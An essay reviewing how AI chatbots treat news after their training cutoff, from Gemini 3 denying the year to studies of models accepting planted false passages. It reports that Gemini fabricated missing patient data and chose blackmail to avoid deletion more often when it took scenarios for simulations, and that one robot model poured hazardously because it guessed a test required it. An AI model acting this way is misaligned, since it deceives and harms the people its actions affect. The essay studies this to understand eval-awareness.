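On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model, and it denied that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. Karpathy showed Gemini articles, images and Google Image Search results. It accused him of generating them with AI and pointed out supposed giveaways in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he did, Gemini searched the web and accepted that he had been right. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025).

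A wrong date makes nearly all recent news look improbable, as the earlier odds calculation showed, but here the date itself was in dispute. The date should have been the easiest belief for Gemini to give up, because a belief about today's date is false by tomorrow. Gemini's training data also gave it good reason to doubt its date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the data extended through 2024. Nobody can use a model before its training data ends, and finishing and testing it takes months more, so Karpathy was very unlikely to be talking to Gemini in 2024. His claim that it was November 2025 was quite likely to be true even before he offered any evidence.

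Karpathy suspected that he had an early version of Gemini with an outdated system prompt. If the prompt gave an old date, Gemini was using its developer's information over a user's, which is often reasonable but depends on the developer keeping the prompt current. An outdated prompt can't be the whole explanation, because users reported similar problems when the prompt gave the right date.

Gemini had some reason to trust its own search results more than Karpathy's pictures of search results, but if a model accepts the date only after a search, users can't correct it when it has no search tool.

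An older model, Gemini 2.5, admitted its error sooner but still treated 2025 as the future. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user noticed that Gemini's reasoning attributed a 2025 date to a faulty system clock. When the user asked about it, Gemini apologized for its "complete error" but then said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

### Real news taken for a test

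Even with search results, Gemini 3 can still treat real events as fictional. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) compares several of the model's answers from February 2026 with the reasoning that users can open and read. When the user asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, however, it had treated 2026 search results that mentioned a second Trump term as satire or an alternate reality.

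Another question was about the vice president hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show from the White House. Gemini reasoned that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing how it handled imaginary futures. It treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence. But a model should expect dates well after its training cutoff in ordinary use, so the date is not evidence of a test.

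Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. In Cohen and Bratman's terms, it accepted the news as a premise for the task without believing it. This takes some extra time and computing power, but the user gets the right name and may never notice anything odd.

Treating real events as fiction can matter when the task depends on whether the material is true. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* describes how Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. Although the system prompt gave the correct date, Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction, edited it for "flow, clarity, and internal consistency", and returned its suggestions without mentioning that it had done so. An editor who thinks a text is fiction has little reason to point out factual errors. When the user in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* asked for the most surprising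 events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered whether the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news. A model that acted on that guess could invent events and present them as real.

Blair suspects that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it began to mistake other situations for evaluations too. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wonders whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the text a model reads. Both explanations are guesses. Another reader makes a sensible proposal that would be easy to try. Developers would tell models during training that their knowledge will one day be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise them as much as they would surprise someone who had spent those months in a cave.

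A more serious worry is that a model may behave differently when it thinks nothing is real. Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that the effect of suspecting a test depends on what kind of test the model has in mind, although researchers often assume that suspicion improves behavior. The researchers ran Gemini through three sets of invented scenarios. In one, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, but some data is missing, and the model can either make it up or let the clinic fail. In another, the model can avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. A second language model read Gemini's full reasoning, picked out the runs in which Gemini clearly regarded the scenario as contrived, and classified what Gemini took it to be.

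Gemini acted unethically less often when it treated the scenario as a possible trap or safety test, and more often when it treated it as a puzzle or simulation. In one run, it reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". In the runs where it clearly identified the scenario as artificial, it behaved hardly any better than it did overall.

Google DeepMind found only an association between regarding a scenario as a simulation and behaving worse, and did not show that the first causes the second. In these tests, Gemini was right that the scenarios were artificial, and no real patients were involved. But a model may make the same judgement about a real clinic because the clinic's records carry dates that seem to be in the future. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a model quick to see ethical problems as puzzles may also do so in real use.

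*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found the more familiar pattern in three other, open-weight models, which acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24 percent of the time when it mentioned one and 39 percent when it did not. In one of the exceptions, a model reasoned that refusing a hazardous pour might be the correct response to a simulated test, but decided that the test probably required the pour, and poured. The reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest models in the study, contained no sign that it suspected a test.

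A model that mistakes real events for tests may become more careful or more reckless, and both are undesirable. The extra care will disappear once the model accepts that the news is real, and the recklessness may harm real people. When a model can't tell whether a situation is real, it would be safer for it to act as if it were, which usually has no downside. For example, the best answer to a question about who leads the Department of War is the same in a test as outside one.

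### A refusal that turned into denials

In what Meta called a small number of cases, its chatbot, Meta AI, denied that the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump had taken place. According to Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen*, Meta had programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about an event right after it happened, because early information is often confused, contradictory or conspiratorial. Meta blamed the denials on hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false statements, and said that it should have updated the chatbot's answers sooner.

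Calling the error a hallucination doesn't explain why the chatbot made it. A plausible explanation is that the policy restricted what the chatbot said without correcting its outdated belief that nobody had shot Trump. If the block missed a question, the model would answer from that belief. This is a guess about Meta's system, but any rule that filters answers without giving the model new information carries the same risk.

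Even where the refusal worked, it led Trump's supporters to accuse Meta of suppressing the story. A chatbot doesn't seem neutral when it declines to discuss a shooting that was widely seen on television, especially if it will discuss other news.

Meta made a related mistake with the photograph of Trump raising his fist after the shooting. Someone had doctored it so that the Secret Service agents appeared to smile, and Meta put a fact-check label on the fake. Its systems then applied the label to the genuine photograph because the two were nearly identical. Like the forged pictures of Maduro under guard, the doctored photograph was not evidence that the event hadn't happened. Even if Karpathy's articles and the blogger's BBC story had been forged, the year would still have been 2025 and Maduro would still have been in New York.

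### Answers that changed back

Some chatbots accept a true report and then go back to denying it. After the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, xAI's Grok denied the shooting, accepted it, and later denied it again. An agent that always believes the last thing it read would behave this way, because false denials are easy to find in the hours after a shooting. Keeping a running total of the evidence, as ranking functions do, would have made Grok's belief harder to reverse.

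In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out*, Abe Gurko (posting as abewontbesilent, 2026) describes using ChatGPT in April 2026 to edit an article that mentioned Mayor Zohran Mamdani. ChatGPT said that the mayor of New York was Eric Adams and conceded only after a long argument. When Gurko wrote about the episode and showed ChatGPT the result, it again said that Adams was the mayor, and added that Gurko could not publish the piece because its whole argument rested on a factual error. This reversal would be expected if Gurko had started a new conversation, since the concession would have disappeared with the old one.

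This denial is harder to excuse than the one about Maduro, because New York elects a mayor every four years and a new term was due to begin on 1 January 2026. A model with the electoral calendar and the current date should already have rated it doubtful that Adams was still in office. A passing mention of a new mayor should then have been enough for it to accept the change, or at least to search. One of Gurko's readers asked ChatGPT the same question and also got Adams, but it corrected itself when told to look up the latest information.

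In April, the blogger who had argued with ChatGPT about Maduro also gave it detailed evidence that Mamdani was mayor of New York, but failed to persuade it. *In That Howling Infinite* reports that on 22 May the blogger asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind, without offering any evidence. ChatGPT said yes and apologized for having so confidently denied that Mamdani was mayor. One message later, it said that it had overcorrected, because it had no evidence for reversing its position either. It ended up suspending judgement on whether Mamdani was mayor, nearly five months after he took office.

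## Experiments in which models accepted false reports

In most experiments, researchers put a false claim in a model's context and count how often the model accepts it. The rates are often high, including for OpenAI's models. Chatbots have also made the opposite error of denying real news. OpenAI's chatbot, for example, was still denying Maduro's capture months after it happened.

### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

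This research began with facts that models already knew. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with formalizing the problem in 2021. They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with a different name, and checked whether models gave the new name or the one learned in training. Models gave the learned name 47 percent of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In 2023, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages that contradicted their learned answers, and the models followed the passages 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. When only the name is swapped, the rest of the passage may not fit it, while a passage written around a false answer is coherent throughout.

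ClashEval (2024), by Kevin Wu and colleagues, altered the answers in passages by varying amounts. Models replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one more than 60 percent of the time. They did this less often when the wrong answer was further from the truth, and more often when their confidence in their initial answer was low. Both tendencies are sensible, and they suggest that models weigh a report against what they learned in training but give that training too little weight.

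A model has no stored answer to weigh against a user's report of an event after its training cutoff. In *FutureBench* (2026), models given no passage correctly answered 1.3 to 10.0 percent of questions about such events. When a passage contained a planted false answer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini repeated it more than 91 percent of the time. This is close to what AGM's Success postulate requires, and it shows that a model that accepts every report will repeat false ones.

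However, a model can repeat an answer from a passage without believing it. A user who supplies a passage and asks a question usually wants to know what the passage says. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when a small model, Qwen3-8B, went along with a false fact in its system prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. The researchers then trained the model to state such facts as its own knowledge. The training worked less well for events after the cutoff, which the model often still attributed to the prompt. Attributing news to its source is a good habit, because a user who reads "according to the article you sent" can tell that the model has no evidence of its own.

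Models that accept false evidence can also reject true evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' cutoffs that the models had first judged false, then showed the models accurate evidence. In a separate test, they showed the models false evidence against older claims that the models had consistently judged correctly.

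| Model | Still rejected true news after accurate evidence | Gave up a correct belief after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 43% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 70% |

Llama3-8B accepted nearly every claim, so it did very well on true news and very badly on false evidence. Phi-4 did badly on both, and making it more cautious or more trusting would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. These are older and mostly small models, and the table's two columns use different claims, so the table is only a rough guide to how well each model distinguishes true claims from false ones.

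The study also offers some support for treating reports as updates. Five of the seven models corrected a firmly held error more often when it concerned a new event than an older matter. For Llama3-8B, the rates were 95 and 31 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, so not all models accept news more readily than corrections.

### Questions with a false premise

Commercial chatbots can search, which should help them avoid both errors. Suzgun and colleagues tested six of them for 14 days in February 2026, using multiple-choice questions in six languages about each day's BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90 to 96 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-5 answered 85 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69 percent. When the chatbots had to write their own answers to one day's questions, their scores were 16 to 17 points lower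 on average.

Turning search off lowered the chatbots' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the US and Canadian questions. They still answered 51 to 61 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for guessing, so they could infer a fair amount from what they already knew.

When the chatbots made mistakes with search on, about 72 percent of the errors came from finding nothing relevant or finding a page with different details. In 123 of all 12,600 answers, or about 1 percent, a chatbot overrode the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. This suggests that chatbots rarely reject news after reading it. But the true rate could be higher, because every question assumed its event had happened and none of the five options let a chatbot deny it. The results still support withholding judgement until the model can check, because checking usually worked.

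Checking worked much less well when the question contained a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues gave four of the chatbots 100 English questions, each of which altered one detail from a real story. For example, an article described the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the question asked who the six survivors were. One of the options repeated the article's description of the victims. Every question also had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". The chatbots answered 88 to 96 percent of ordinary questions correctly, but 19 to 70 percent of these.

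| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Accepted it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 20% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 22% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 64% | 19% |

Spotting a false premise and finding the right answer seem to be partly separate skills, though four chatbots are too few to be conclusive. Grok answered more questions correctly than it flagged, so it must have got at least 11 right without pointing out the error. Claude noticed the false premise but still chose a wrong answer in at least 32 cases. Under selective revision, the chatbot should have accepted that an avalanche had happened and rejected only the altered detail. It would still have needed more evidence to find the correct detail.

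Language models tend to agree with users' opinions, which is called sycophancy. Suzgun and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a chatbot accepts the user's version of events and then looks for material that fits it. This weakens any policy that relies on checking. For example, a chatbot that searches for "Lake Tahoe avalanche six survivors" has already assumed part of what it needs to check. It would do better to search for the avalanche first and compare what it finds with the question.

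These false premises were subtle, and many people would miss them too. The test is weak evidence about whether a chatbot with search would accept an entirely invented war or resignation. It also doesn't show how often the chatbots would wrongly flag a true premise, since the ordinary questions had no option for rejecting one. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at spotting false premises, but Gemini 3 has also mistaken real news from 2026 for a simulation, so some of its success could come from a tendency to doubt true and false premises alike.

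### Forecasts that followed an invented article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked models to forecast share prices and the outcomes of prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. Each model made one forecast from genuine news and another with an invented article placed first among the five passages it read. When the original forecast contradicted the article, the model switched to the article's side 82 percent of the time for shares and 74 percent of the time for prediction markets. When the models repeated the share forecasts without the article, only 17 percent reversed.

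A real article in the same position changed about a third as many decisions. For shares, the real article changed 22 percent of decisions and the invented one changed 64 percent. For prediction markets, the figures were 17 and 52 percent. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the invented claim caused most of the effect, rather than the mere presence of another document.

The invented articles reported events directly relevant to the question, while the genuine ones were other stories from the same period. A true report of an equally important event might have changed just as many forecasts, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show that false reports influence models more because they are false. Anyone who reads that a company has lost its biggest customer should lower their forecast of its share price, unless they have reason to doubt the report.

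The models seldom expressed such doubt. When a single model made the forecast, it gave the invented event as its reason 95 percent of the time and questioned whether the event was real only 6 percent of the time. In one larger system, a supervising model reviewed ten forecasts and noted in 29 percent of runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor could replace the average forecast only when it was highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so its doubts could rarely change the answer.

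### A useful signal with a bad threshold

Zhang and Stadie then showed four of the models each passage separately, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

| Model | Invented passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% |

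Claude Sonnet 5 called two-thirds of the real news fabricated. Yet when forecasting share prices, it changed its forecasts to agree with an invented article 75 percent of the time.

Signal detection theory helps explain how both can be true. It assumes that an observer has some internal level of suspicion about each passage and says "fabricated" when that level passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe the observer. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart genuine and invented passages are in suspicion. The criterion, c, measures where the threshold lies. With H for the share of invented passages called fabricated and F for the share of genuine ones, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

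d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the four models together, z(0.979) is 2.03 and z(0.457) is −0.11. This gives

d′ = 2.03 + 0.11 = 2.14

c = −½ × (2.03 − 0.11) = −0.96

An observer who can't tell the passages apart has a d′ of 0, so 2.14 means that the models distinguished them well. A c of 0 would put the threshold midway between the two kinds of passage. The negative value means that the models labeled passages "fabricated" much too readily.

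The threshold that produces the fewest errors depends on how common invented passages are. If there are g genuine passages for each invented one, and both errors are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(g)/d′. In the table, d′ stays at 2.14 and only the threshold changes.

| Threshold | c | Invented passages caught | Genuine passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' own | −0.96 | 98% | 46% |
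| Midway | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| Best if 1 passage in 5 is invented | 0.65 | 66% | 4% |
| Best if 1 passage in 100 is invented | 2.15 | 14% | under 0.1% |

In this test, one passage in five was invented. The models made about 37 errors per 100 passages, nearly all of them by rejecting genuine news. Accepting every passage would have produced only 20 errors. The models still had useful information, because the best threshold would have reduced the errors to about 10.

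A verdict of "fabricated" was also weak evidence. It was only 2.1 times as likely for an invented passage as for a genuine one, so if one passage in a hundred is invented, the verdict raises the probability that a passage is invented from 1 percent to about 2 percent. A verdict of "genuine" was much stronger evidence, since it was 26 times as likely for a genuine passage as for an invented one.

When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was invented, they picked the right one 94 percent of the time. With this instruction the threshold doesn't matter, because the model only has to find the most suspicious passage. The models did better than the roughly 82 percent that a d′ of 2.14 predicts. Reading the passages together may have helped, and the d′ probably understates the models' sensitivity because it combines four models with different thresholds. Position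 could also have helped if the invented passage came first, as it did in the forecasting test.

When forecasting, the models behaved as if they had a very different criterion (c). If we count explanations in which a model questioned the invented event as detections, and assume that sensitivity (d′) stayed at 2.14, a detection rate of 6 percent puts c at about 2.6. This comparison is rough, but it shows how a model can reject genuine news when asked to look for fakes and rely on invented news when asked for a forecast. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. In its tests, changes meant to make models more or less willing to answer mainly moved the criterion, while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

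These results count against both accepting every report and simply telling a model to be suspicious. They support judging the source while using a realistic estimate of how often reports are false, which serves as the prior odds in Bayes's theorem.

It is unclear what the models' signal consists of. One AI model wrote all the invented articles, so the other models may have detected its style. Style is weak evidence about whether an event happened, since a newspaper can use AI to write up real news. A single sentence typed by a user also gives a model less style to detect than an article does.

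### Judging a claim without an article

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested short claims with no article attached. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated US adults, rated how believable it found 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff. The researchers also asked what basis the model had for judging each claim. It reported no reliable factual basis for 108 of the false claims and general knowledge of the topic for 122. The other 10 fell into smaller categories.

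Where the model had general knowledge, it rated true claims 1.27 points higher than false ones on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.28 points higher where it reported no basis for judging. This is good evidence for assessing plausibility in the first case and withholding judgement in the second.

Overall, the model had a 68 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.67, far below the 2.14 for whole articles. The studies used different models, so the missing text may explain only part of the gap.

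Guo and colleagues then gave the model a briefing on common persuasion tactics, with a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. The 68 percent rose to 81 percent, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.25. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, so the briefing did more than shift the model's threshold for belief. Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. However, GPT-4o had written all the false claims, and the briefing might not help with a plainly worded hoax.

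A general instruction to verify is less effective. In *FutureBench*, it stopped Claude 3.7 from giving 247 planted answers, but the model refused to answer in 243 of those cases and answered correctly in only four. It also withheld 290 answers that it had previously got right from true passages, and its accuracy on those passages fell from 71.6 to 56.0 percent. Under a policy of withholding judgement, refusing to repeat a planted answer is a success, but losing true answers is a substantial drawback. The same instruction increased the rate at which o4-mini repeated planted answers by 13.7 points.

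Asking a model to judge each document before answering is more promising. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the documents it needed to answer 144 questions, and it answered 70.8 percent correctly. Adding misleading documents, some of them outdated or fabricated, lowered its accuracy to 43.1 percent. When a reasoning model first removed documents that seemed irrelevant or unreliable, accuracy rose to 57.6 percent. Qwen3.8-27B improved by a similar amount, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 34.8 to 19.8 percent.

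Hu and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. Exchanging the web addresses of correct and false documents lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Hu and colleagues had given the false documents addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", so this result may be consistent with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that models barely distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. Models may notice an obviously suspicious address and still miss the difference between two real newspapers.

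Unlike Suzgun and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that models had more trouble using evidence than finding it. This is probably because the questions differed. Questions about BBC stories usually have a clear answer once a chatbot finds the right page, while many of Hu and colleagues' questions came from a collection designed to be too hard for leading models. A model with a search tool therefore has less need to withhold judgement about simple news, but it may still need to do so when its sources conflict.

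How long a model should withhold judgement depends on how quickly evidence arrives. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,392 claims about news from November 2025, about a third of them ambiguous by design, and had people decide which ones the available evidence could settle. With evidence from at least three days before the event, 84 percent of the claims were impossible to judge. By the day of the headline, this had fallen to 36 percent, and it barely changed over the next three days. The more capable models recognized many of the claims as unverifiable when given only the early evidence. For prominent news, these results support withholding judgement at first and searching again within a day.

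### The plain report of a surprising event

These experiments don't test what happens when a user tells a model about a true and surprising event without supplying an article. Guo and colleagues used claims without evidence, but they asked for believability ratings instead of having a user report the news in conversation. They also didn't choose their true claims for being surprising. Sun and colleagues used true news that models had rejected, but supplied evidence with it.

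*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after 16 February 2026. It asks them whether a statement is accurate, and the statement gives either the current value or the outdated one. Comparing the answers shows whether a model agrees more readily with the outdated claim than with the true one. But the user is asking a question and the model has search results, so the test doesn't show how much a model trusts a user's word.

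The high acceptance rates for articles may therefore not apply to a message such as "US forces captured Maduro this morning." A single sentence gives the model less evidence than an article, and this one contradicts an outdated belief. ChatGPT's denials suggest that models sometimes reject such messages, but don't show how often.

A fair test would need surprising events that happened and equally surprising ones that didn't. Researchers could find both on prediction markets by collecting events that traders had given about a 5 percent chance. They could then report each event in a plain sentence to a model without search. Since the true and false reports would look alike, the model shouldn't be able to tell them apart, and its answers would mainly show how readily it believes users. When a report concerns an officeholder, researchers could also ask the model to draft a letter to that person,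 to see whether it relies on the report or only acknowledges it.
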